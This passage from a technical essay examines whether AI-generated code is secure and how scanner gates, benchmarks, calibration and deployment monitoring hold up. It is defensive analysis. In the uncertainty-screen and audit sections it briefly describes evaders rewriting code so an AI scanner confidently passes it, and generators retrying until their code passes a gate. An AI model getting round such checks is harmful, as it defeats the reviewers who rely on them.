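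Properties of the text also fall outside the theorem. A tool can always decide whether a program contains the word `eval`, for example.

A scanner cannot judge whether the line in the clinics' code is correct without knowing the clinic's rule. This problem is separate from undecidability, since anyone can see what the line does. Writing the rule down solves it, but by Rice's theorem, no scanner can decide for every program whether it follows such a rule.

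### Proofs that need no business rule

Some behaviour, such as writing past the end of a buffer, is wrong in almost any program, so a tool can look for it without a specification from the owner. In *Broken by Default*, Blain and Noiseux (2026) did this for 3,500 programs that seven language models wrote in response to 500 prompts.

COBALT first uses pattern matching to find suspicious code. It then expresses each possible error as a formula and passes it to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make the formula true. Typically, a C program reserves memory for n integers of 4 bytes each. If n is 2³⁰ + 1 and the computer keeps only 32 bits of the product, 4n wraps around to 4. The program then reserves room for one integer but may try to write more than a billion. COBALT flagged 55.8% of the programs, and Z3 found values that satisfied the formula for 1,055 findings.

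The comparison with other tools used an earlier set of 250 programs, in which COBALT had 90 findings with a Z3 proof. Six other tools, including Semgrep and CodeQL, together caught 2 of the 90, and CodeQL caught none. Both catches were partly luck, because Semgrep flagged a risky text-copying function in the same program, not the overflow.

Z3 could choose any 32-bit value for n, so its proof shows that the arithmetic can overflow, but not that an attacker can supply the value that causes it. An earlier check or the calling code might block that value. On most current computers, C would also do this multiplication in 64 bits, where the same n does not cause wraparound. Blain and Noiseux built attacks for seven selected findings and got six to work, which supports those six but provides little evidence about the other proofs. Overflow also cannot explain the misses on the 22 Python programs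 among the 90, since Python's ordinary integers do not wrap around.

Blain and Noiseux founded Cobalt AI, and the 90 cases came from their own tool, COBALT. It therefore catches all of them, while the vulnerabilities it misses are left out of the comparison. Blain and Noiseux have published the prompts, results and scripts, so others can check the findings. A fairer comparison would start from vulnerabilities that none of the tools being compared had selected.

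The prompts also cover a narrow range of weaknesses: memory allocation, integer arithmetic, password handling, cryptography, and input that reaches databases, files or commands. None of these depends on a business rule. The study is evidence that common tools miss some arithmetic errors, but a solver like this could not check access to records at clinic B until someone wrote down who may read which record.

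### Code that works but fails security tests

Joint benchmarks run one set of tests to check whether a program works and another to check whether an attack on it succeeds. *SPLASH* ran both sets on 63,684 programs that 12 generators wrote for 899 tasks, most of them in Python. It also tested two frontier models and two small agents on 80 tasks, 64 of which come from CWEval.

| Generator | Tasks | Share of working programs that fail a security test |
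|---|---|---|
| 11 open-weight models | 899 | 24% to 60% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 899 | 21% |
| Two agents built on small open-weight models | 80 | 31% and 34% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 80 | 8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80 | 6% |

The frontier models are much safer on these tasks, though 80 tasks are too few to rank the two. Larger programs seem harder. BaxBench tasks require complete web backends, which are then tested with attacks. In a run described below, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote working programs for 26 of 28 tasks, and 17 of those 26 counted as secure.

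Passing shows only that a program is secure against the attacks in its tests. These benchmarks mostly test standard weakness types, so the 6% and 8% do not measure how often the models get a business rule wrong.

### When every draft has the same flaw

A common way to detect a model's mistakes is to ask for several answers and distrust those that disagree. This works badly for insecure code. In *SPLASH*, 86% of the insecure working programs had only insecure siblings, meaning other programs from the same model, task and sampling temperature. Each set had three programs, so a program had at most two siblings. If programs had been insecure independently, at the overall rate of 37%, the figure would have been about 14% for those with two siblings and 37% for those with one.

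The models' uncertainty about the tokens they generated also did little to distinguish insecure code from secure code. Ranking programs by this uncertainty placed an insecure program above a secure one 61% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. On CWEval, the figure was only 47%.

Undetected logical errors matter for systems such as joint-CRC, which scores a prompt by the size of the largest group of drafts that pass the tests and the analyser. If all eight drafts omit the same permission check and the analyser has no rule for it, they form a group of eight and get the highest possible score. Calibrating with the same analyser would hide the missing check, while calibrating with separate security tests would reveal it and require the system to withhold more code. In *SPLASH*, static analysers reported a relevant weakness in 15% of the insecure programs and 12% of the secure ones.

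*SPLASH* proposes a score that does not rely on disagreement. An auditor model reads the finished program and calculates how likely it would be to copy each token (a word or part of a word) under two instructions. One asks for a security review and the other for a review of style. The score of a token is

log P(token | style review) − log P(token | security review).

A high value means the security reviewer would probably have written something else there. When a check is missing, the high value usually falls on the code just after the place where the check belongs. The method adds the positive values within each statement and uses the highest statement total as the program's score.

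When a set of six drafts contained both secure and insecure working programs, picking the one with the lowest score gave a secure program 74% of the time, compared with 54% for a random pick. But choosing among drafts cannot help when all of them are insecure.

The new score is still a weak basis for blocking insecure code. On a sample where it raised false alarms on 12% of secure programs, it caught 32% of the insecure ones. At the same false-alarm rate, static analysers caught 18% and GPT-5.6 Sol as a judge caught 21%. A threshold that missed only 5% of insecure programs, instead of 68%, would block far more secure ones.

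Tasks involving programs that use resources without a limit show the effect of a missing specification. In 98% of these tasks, the security test enforces a limit that the prompt doesn't include. When an auditor model answered only whether each program was vulnerable, its answers ranked insecure programs above secure ones just 16% of the time, much worse than guessing.

### Asking the model how confident it is

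A model could also output an estimate of how likely its own code is to be secure. *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code* (Siddiq, Rahman and Santos, 2026) tested this on 36,000 Python programs from GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-2.0-Flash and Qwen3-Coder-Next, all older or smaller than today's leading models.

About 14% of GPT-4o-mini's programs were secure. In one of the study's tables, 33.9% of all its programs were insecure even though the model was at least 80% confident in them; another table gives 16.9%. Because so few programs were secure, even the lower figure means that more than half of the programs it was confident about were insecure. The discussion gives a failure rate of about 33% among confident programs, but the study's formula divides by all programs, so the true rate must be higher.

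Part of this overconfidence is about whether the code works. Siddiq and colleagues counted a program as secure only if it also passed its functional tests, although they had asked the model to assume it would pass them. Discarding programs that failed those tests reduced the average gap between confidence and results by 31% to 39%. The gap was much larger on tasks set in whole repositories, but 45% to 82% of the increase came from changes that did not build.

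Inflated confidence does not in itself harm a coverage guarantee, because only the order of the scores matters. But if a model assigns the same confidence to its insecure programs as to its secure ones, its scores are no more useful to a gate than random ones.

### Audits of generated applications

Studies of whole applications find many permission errors. Deng, Fan and Meng (2026), in *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, audited 200 public web applications built almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable, a service that creates applications from a description. They confirmed 1,186 vulnerabilities, and 91% of the applications had at least one. The risk was concentrated in broken access control, injection and authentication failures. Broken access control on one platform for healthcare providers exposed a large amount of customer information.

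Four language-model audits of each application produced 11,150 raw reports. After merging duplicates, Deng and colleagues had an agent test the remaining candidates with harmless attacks, and two of them reviewed each one that passed. This makes the confirmed cases fairly trustworthy, but the count omits flaws that all four audits overlooked. Reviewers can recognise without asking the owner that patient data should be private, but they are less likely to notice a refund limit that differs from the shop's policy. The audit therefore probably undercounts wrong rules. The audit also has no comparison group of human-written applications.

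The security company Tenzai directly tested how coding agents handle business rules. According to SecurityWeek, four of five agents built shops that accepted negative orders when the prompt did not say that orders must be positive, and three allowed products with a negative price. Holmes and McLaughlin report in *Anthropic and OpenAI's Coding Tools Produce Websites with Security Flaws* that the tools came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor, Replit and Devin, and that Tenzai found no clear winner.

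Coding agents do better where standard protections exist, but something like a shop's refund policy has no ready-made protection. A talk at AppSec Day Israel (2026) described tests of coding agents that found no exploitable SQL injection or cross-site scripting (an attack that plants code in a web page). The agents consistently used database commands that keep data separate from instructions, and web frameworks that make planted code harmless.

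Help Net Security's *AI coding agents keep repeating decade-old security mistakes* covers a DryRun study in which many flaws were also errors of logic or authorisation. Pattern-based tools do not check, for instance, whether a game verifies the cost of an unlock on the server. DryRun and Tenzai sell security products, so they have an interest in finding such gaps. Five agents are also a small sample.

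### Security tests

A test can check a business rule if someone knows the rule. For the Graylog flaw, Yang and colleagues used a test that recorded who made each request and raised an alarm only if an unauthorised user obtained a real token for someone else. They confirmed that the test detected the attack on the vulnerable version and raised no alarm on the patched one.

Such a test covers only the violation its writer had in mind. Tests can also reject good code. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) found that one BaxBench test logs in with the password "pass1", so an application that requires eight-character passwords fails. On DualGauge, a benchmark in which a language model judges test results, two programs that never ran during testing passed every security test.

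If a team labels its calibration set with such tests, the first error makes the gate miss vulnerabilities and the second fills the set with safe code.

### Written requirements

Adding security requirements to the prompt is meant to prevent flaws as the model writes the code. Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, had Claude Code and Codex each build 100 applications twice, once with an extra paragraph of security requirements. The paragraph reduced scanner findings per application by about a third. It also roughly doubled the number of outside packages the applications declared, which brought in more packages with known serious flaws. Nobody confirmed that the findings were real flaws, so the reduction may partly reflect code that avoids the patterns the scanners look for. *Broken by Default* found a much smaller effect with its own tool, where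 the share of programs flagged fell from 64.8% to 60.8%.

A general paragraph can also contain the wrong rule. Andročec's version required users to act only on their own resources. That rule would suit many shops, but it would stop the staff of clinic A from opening their patients' records.

Farinha tested requirements that a tool selected for each task from a security manual he had written himself, without seeing the benchmark's tests. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote the DualGauge programs, and Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the BaxBench programs in the table.

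| Result | Without requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| DualGauge: passes all security tests | 26 of 59 | 46 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passes all functional tests | 25 of 59 | 20 of 59 |
| DualGauge: passes both | 12 of 59 | 18 of 59 |
| BaxBench: passes the functional tests | 26 of 28 | 21 of 28 |
| BaxBench: works and counts as secure | 17 of 28 | 18 of 28 |

Security improved clearly on DualGauge, but the gain in programs that passed both functional and security tests could be due to chance on both DualGauge and BaxBench. On BaxBench, six programs failed functional tests that their counterparts had passed. Four were stricter than the tests allowed, for example by rejecting a short password, and two had ordinary bugs. Farinha classified the failures himself after seeing the results.

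He proposes measuring conformance, the share of applicable requirements that a program satisfies. The programs in his BaxBench run cited requirement numbers in their comments, so he could trace many requirements to code. For 15 requirements that each call for one specific control, a text search found that 95% of the citations were in files containing that control. The search does not show whether the control works.

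Even if a program met every requirement, the requirements themselves could be wrong or incomplete. In one BaxBench task, the tool returned 41 requirements, but none covered regular expressions that can run almost forever on an attacker's input. The program failed the test for that weakness.

Written requirements could also improve the gate. A team could give the scanner a function with a requirement and label each pair by whether the function violates the requirement. The two clinics would then supply different requirements, so the scanner could score the same line differently for each. The 5% would apply to violations of written requirements, provided new pairs resemble the calibration pairs, but not to violations of unwritten rules.

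### Formal proof and checks while the program runs

Writing a requirement in a form that a machine can check removes some of the remaining doubt. *Anota* (2025) lets people add notes to code stating what should be allowed, then runs the program on many automatically generated inputs and reports violations. The researchers tried to rediscover known flaws in 47 applications, but the person who wrote the notes knew which type of flaw each application contained, which makes the task easier than protecting new code. The tool finds a violation only if someone thought to add the rule and some input triggers the violation.

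*Towards Tackling Application Logic Flaws through Autonomous Formal-Logic Modeling and Automated Reasoning* (2026) uses a language model to help describe a system and its security rules in formal logic, then searches for violations automatically. It found 30 previously unknown logic flaws across 28 makers of internet-connected devices. A flaw is easier to confirm than the absence of flaws, because someone can try the attack on the real device. A proof of safety can cover every input, but it holds for the real device only if the formal description matches the device.

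The proved rule can also be too weak. Suppose the shop proves that no refund request pays out more than the customer paid for the order. The customer who paid €60 can still collect €60 twice, because the rule doesn't limit the total across requests.

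## Checking a guarantee after deployment

A team can easily count a deployed gate's false alarms, because a reviewer reads every function the gate stops. A vulnerable function that the gate misses passes unreviewed, along with thousands of safe ones. If the miss rate climbs from 5% to 30%, the only immediate effect is slightly fewer alarms, which the team may mistake for an improvement.

### Labels that arrive years later

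A missed flaw can go unnoticed for years, as Heartbleed did. *How Long Do Vulnerabilities Live in the Code?* (Alexopoulos, Brack and colleagues, 2022) estimates how long 5,914 publicly recorded vulnerabilities had stayed in the code of 11 open-source projects. The overall average was about four years, and project averages ranged from about two years for Chromium to about seven for OpenSSL.

The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, in which the chance of discovery stays the same from year to year. If the mean lifetime is four years, people find about 22% of the vulnerabilities within one year and 71% within five. A team that counts the scanner's misses after a year would therefore see only about a fifth of them.

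Even that is probably optimistic, because the study could include only vulnerabilities that somebody found, disclosed and fixed. Some vendors patch flaws without disclosing them. According to Sridharkumar, Al Hajj Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), many vulnerabilities in open-source software stay unreported, unpatched or undisclosed for long periods. The delay may also be growing, as *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) found that the average lifespan of vulnerabilities in public package collections had risen by 85%.

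Qu (2026), in *Kernel bugs hide for 2 years on average. Some hide for 20*, traced 125,183 bugs in the Linux kernel, not all of them security flaws. The bugs lasted 2.1 years on average, and the longest-lived lasted 20.7 years. Slashdot's *How Long Does It Take to Fix Linux Kernel Bugs?* gives the median as 0.7 years, so a minority of long-lived bugs pulls up the average.

AI tools are now finding some of these old flaws. Linux Journal's *AI Uncovers a 15-Year-Old Linux Kernel Root Vulnerability Hidden Since 2011* describes GhostLock, which lets an ordinary user take full control of a machine. *A critical Linux kernel vulnerability that remained hidden for nine years* reports a similar discovery. A jump in known misses may therefore reflect better searching rather than a worse gate.

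### How Prom rejects unreliable predictions

Because labels arrive so late, several methods look for trouble in the inputs and scores alone. Wang, Lenihan and Wang (2025), in *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization*, introduced Prom, an open-source toolkit that decides whether to trust a model's prediction about a new piece of code. With its default settings, it works as follows:

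1. Before deployment, Prom sets aside 10% of the training data, up to 1,000 examples, for calibration. It gives each example a nonconformity score, which is high if the example fits badly with what the model has learned.
2. For a new input, Prom selects the half of the calibration set that is closest to it in the model's own numerical representation. It then shrinks the scores of these examples, more so for distant ones. If the input is far from all of them, its own score looks unusually high.
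3. Prom calculates the input's credibility. Among the selected examples with the predicted label, this is the share that score at least as high as the input. If 3 of 100 do, credibility is 0.03.
4. Prom lists the labels that are plausible for the input and calculates its confidence, exp(−(number of labels − 1)²/18). One plausible label gives a confidence of 1, and eight give about 0.07.
5. If credibility and confidence are both below 0.9, the result is a vote to reject the prediction. Prom does this with four different nonconformity scores and takes a majority vote.

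Applied as written, these defaults would never reject a prediction from a scanner whose only labels are "vulnerable" and "safe". At most two labels can be plausible, so confidence never falls below about 0.946. A team would need to use Prom's automatic search for better settings. Step 2 also shrinks the calibration scores but not the new score, so the usual rank argument can't be used to establish a limit on false rejections.

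The bug-detection test required models to classify 4,000 vulnerable C programs by which of eight weakness types each contained. After training on programs from 2013 to 2020, the models correctly classified only 12.5% to 15.6% of those from 2021 to 2023, compared with about 12.5% for guessing.

Prom rejected every wrong prediction, but about 86% of the predictions were wrong, and rejecting every prediction would also have caught them all. The share of correct predictions that Prom rejected is more informative, but the paper's text gives it only as an average of 14% over five tasks, four of which are about making programs run faster.

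After people relabelled at most 5% of the rejected programs and the researchers retrained the models on them, average accuracy rose from 13.5% to 72.5%, about 95% of its level before the change in the code. Since nearly all the predictions were wrong before retraining, relabelling a random 5% might have worked almost as well.

The test included no safe code, so it doesn't show whether Prom would flag a vulnerable function that a scanner scores as safe. The team also has to recalibrate after retraining the scanner, as after any other scanner update.

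### Screening out unusual inputs

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SConU*, put a screen in front of an ordinary conformal rule for language models that answer questions. For each new question, they measure the model's uncertainty and calculate

p = (1 + number of calibration questions with at least as much uncertainty) / (n + 1).

The system declines to judge a function if its uncertainty is too high compared with the calibration set. With 499 calibration functions and a 5% cut-off, this screen would stop a function at the gate if at most 24 calibration functions were at least as uncertain. It would stop at most 5% of vulnerable functions like those in the calibration set. Adding the screen to a gate cannot raise the miss rate, because it only stops more code.

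However, a screen based on uncertainty cannot catch confident mistakes. If an evader rewrites code so that the scanner labels it safe with high confidence, the code passes both the screen and the gate. Measuring unfamiliarity directly might work better, but the embedding distance that Ievtushenko and colleagues used had an AUROC of only 0.739 for spotting unfamiliar code, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

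SConU also keeps every question in its calibration set. Some earlier methods dropped questions for which the model produced no acceptable answer, which makes the calibration set easier than the questions users ask. A scanner team would make the same mistake if it discarded its lowest-scoring vulnerable functions as outliers. The threshold would rise, and the gate would miss more than 5% of vulnerable functions.

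### Watching the share that passes

A team can also check many inputs together. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2023), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, set ten confidence thresholds and used old, unlabelled images to calculate the lowest share of inputs that the model should accept at each. Their detector raises an alarm if the accepted shares in a window of recent images fall too far below these limits.

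In tests on three networks, the detector ranked a window of 10 changed images above a window of 10 unchanged images 78% to 89% of the time. With windows of 50 images, this rose to 94% or 95%. The changes included added noise, rotation and deliberate attacks.

Missed vulnerabilities are harder to detect this way because so little code is vulnerable. In the earlier example with 10,000 functions, 200 were vulnerable and 68.7% of all functions passed. If the miss rate jumped from 5% to 50%, the share that passed would rise only to 69.6%. In a batch of 500 functions, chance alone typically moves that share by about two percentage points.

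The miss rate can rise while the functions' text and scores stay the same, as in the earlier buffer example, so no test of the text or scores can detect the rise. If the gate misses 10 of 200 vulnerable functions and a change elsewhere in the program makes 90 other functions it passed vulnerable, its miss rate rises from 5% to 34% (100 of 290).

Conversely, scores can change without harm. If a new logging library makes the scanner flag 1,000 more safe functions, the share that passes falls by ten percentage points, but the miss rate stays at 5%. A change can even help. In *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), which tests models on data in tables, a model that predicts income from census records was 9.5 points more accurate on women, the new group, than on men.

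### Alarms for harmful changes

Some label-free methods are designed to ignore harmless changes. In *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) train a second model to estimate where the first one makes large errors, then track how often it predicts one. Their limit on false alarms assumes that the second model does not wrongly flag good predictions more often than before. They acknowledge that this assumption doesn't always hold exactly, though the violations in their tests were small.

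Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, instead create many slightly different versions of a model and raise an alarm if one of them disagrees with the original unusually often. This method also needs assumptions about the change. If every version classifies a new kind of flaw as safe, they will all agree and there will be no alarm.

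Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, point out that such assumptions are hard to check, and they add a small number of true labels instead. Suppose a language-model judge marks 3% of 10,000 passed functions as vulnerable. Auditors check a separate random sample of 600, in which they find 3 vulnerable functions and the judge marks 12. The estimated residual risk is

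3% + (3 − 12)/600 = 1.5%.

The auditors' results alone would give 0.5%, but the judge's marks suggest that their sample was cleaner than the rest. The estimate is right on average however inaccurate the judge is, and a more accurate one makes the estimate more precise.

Zhang and colleagues' method also lets the team check the results as often as it likes. A team that repeats an ordinary test every week will eventually get a false alarm by chance, so the method uses bounds that hold at all times at once. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) uses such bounds too, and its procedure can also use labels that arrive late.

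The guarantee limits false alarms but not the delay before a warning. The method tracks the average error since deployment, which changes slowly. Suppose a gate's miss rate is 5% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 20%, and the team wants an alarm when the average exceeds 10%. With the same number of vulnerable functions each week, the average takes another 25 weeks to reach 10%, even if the team learns of every miss immediately.

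### How many functions to audit

The simplest check of residual risk is to audit a random sample of the functions the scanner passed. If a share r of these functions is vulnerable, the chance of finding no vulnerability in a sample of n is (1 − r)ⁿ. For n = 600, this chance falls below 5% once r exceeds about 0.5%. A clean audit of 600 functions therefore supports a residual risk below about 0.5% at 95% confidence.

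This is much weaker evidence about the miss rate. If 0.5% of the 6,870 functions that passed in the earlier example were vulnerable, the gate would have missed about 34 vulnerable functions. It caught 190, so its miss rate would be about 15%.

To show that residual risk is below 0.15%, auditors would need to check about 2,000 functions and find none vulnerable. If the true rate were exactly 0.15%, a sample that large would contain three vulnerable functions on average, so auditors would probably find at least one. Even in a sample of 600, they would find at least one about 59% of the time.

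Checking the miss rate directly requires vulnerable functions that people found without the gate's help, and that the team did not use for training or calibration. If the gate catches all of 59 such functions, its miss rate is below about 5% at 95% confidence, by the same calculation. A team can allow a few misses if it collects more functions:

| Misses allowed | Vulnerable functions needed | Chance of success if the true miss rate is 2% |
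|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 5 | 208 | 76% |

A gate with a true miss rate of exactly 5% meets the guarantee but fails each of these tests at least 95% of the time. The team must also choose the row in advance. If the team starts with 59 functions and adds more each time the gate misses one, the confidence level no longer holds.

### Planted bugs and public records

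The calculation for 59 functions assumes a random sample of the vulnerabilities the gate will be used on. Planted bugs are easy to collect, but they reflect what their author thought of and may be simpler than real mistakes. An artificial edit can also leave traces that the scanner can detect, such as a missing check in code that has one everywhere else.

Publicly disclosed vulnerabilities are real, but they include only those that people looked for and found. Suppose half of all vulnerabilities are easy to find, and the gate misses 1% of the easy ones and 9% of the rest. Its true miss rate is 5%, but an audit based on early disclosures might include only easy cases and estimate the rate at 1%. The scanner may also have been trained on public vulnerabilities.

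Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant difference in vulnerability lifetime between weakness types within the same project. Early disclosures may therefore be less biased towards particular types than expected. They can still over-represent the more obvious examples of each type and the projects that people search more.

Vulnerabilities found in released code have an additional bias, because every one that went through the gate is a miss. To estimate a miss rate, the team also needs to count the vulnerabilities the gate stopped.

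### What audits cannot find

Auditors, like any source of labels, miss some errors. If they recognise 60% of vulnerable functions, an audit of 600 functions that finds no vulnerabilities supports a residual risk below about 0.8%, rather than the 0.5% it would support if they recognised all of them. If nobody tells them that clinic B restricts access to patient records, they will accept code that breaks this rule, however many functions they read.

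Even a clean audit of past code does not bound how much of an attacker's code will pass the scanner in the future. An attacker who learns how the scanner works after the audit can submit code unlike anything in the sample.

### What a published guarantee should state

A reader who sees only "at most 5% of vulnerable functions will pass" can't tell whether the guarantee applies to their code. The table gives the missing facts for a hypothetical team.

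| Fact | Example | Outside the guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner version | Fixed model weights, prompt, sampling settings and scoring program, with t = 0.30 | The provider updates the model |
| Code population | C functions that employees write for 60 named repositories | The company starts a Go service |
| Dates | Calibration code from 2024 and 2025; recalibration due in January 2027 | Code submitted after the due date |
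| Label source | Memory errors that auditors confirmed by running the code | A missing permission check |
| Unit | One vulnerable function; 499 used for calibration | The chance that a whole program contains a miss |
| Number of tries | One submission, then human review | A code generator that retries until its code passes |
| Permitted edits | Renaming of local variables, which the scanner replaces with standard names | A rewrite that changes the structure of the code |

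The team should also state that the 5% is an average over calibration draws, or give the confidence level if it chose a more conservative threshold. If it has audited the gate, it should publish the date, the sampling method, how many functions it checked and how many it found vulnerable, so readers can calculate the bound.
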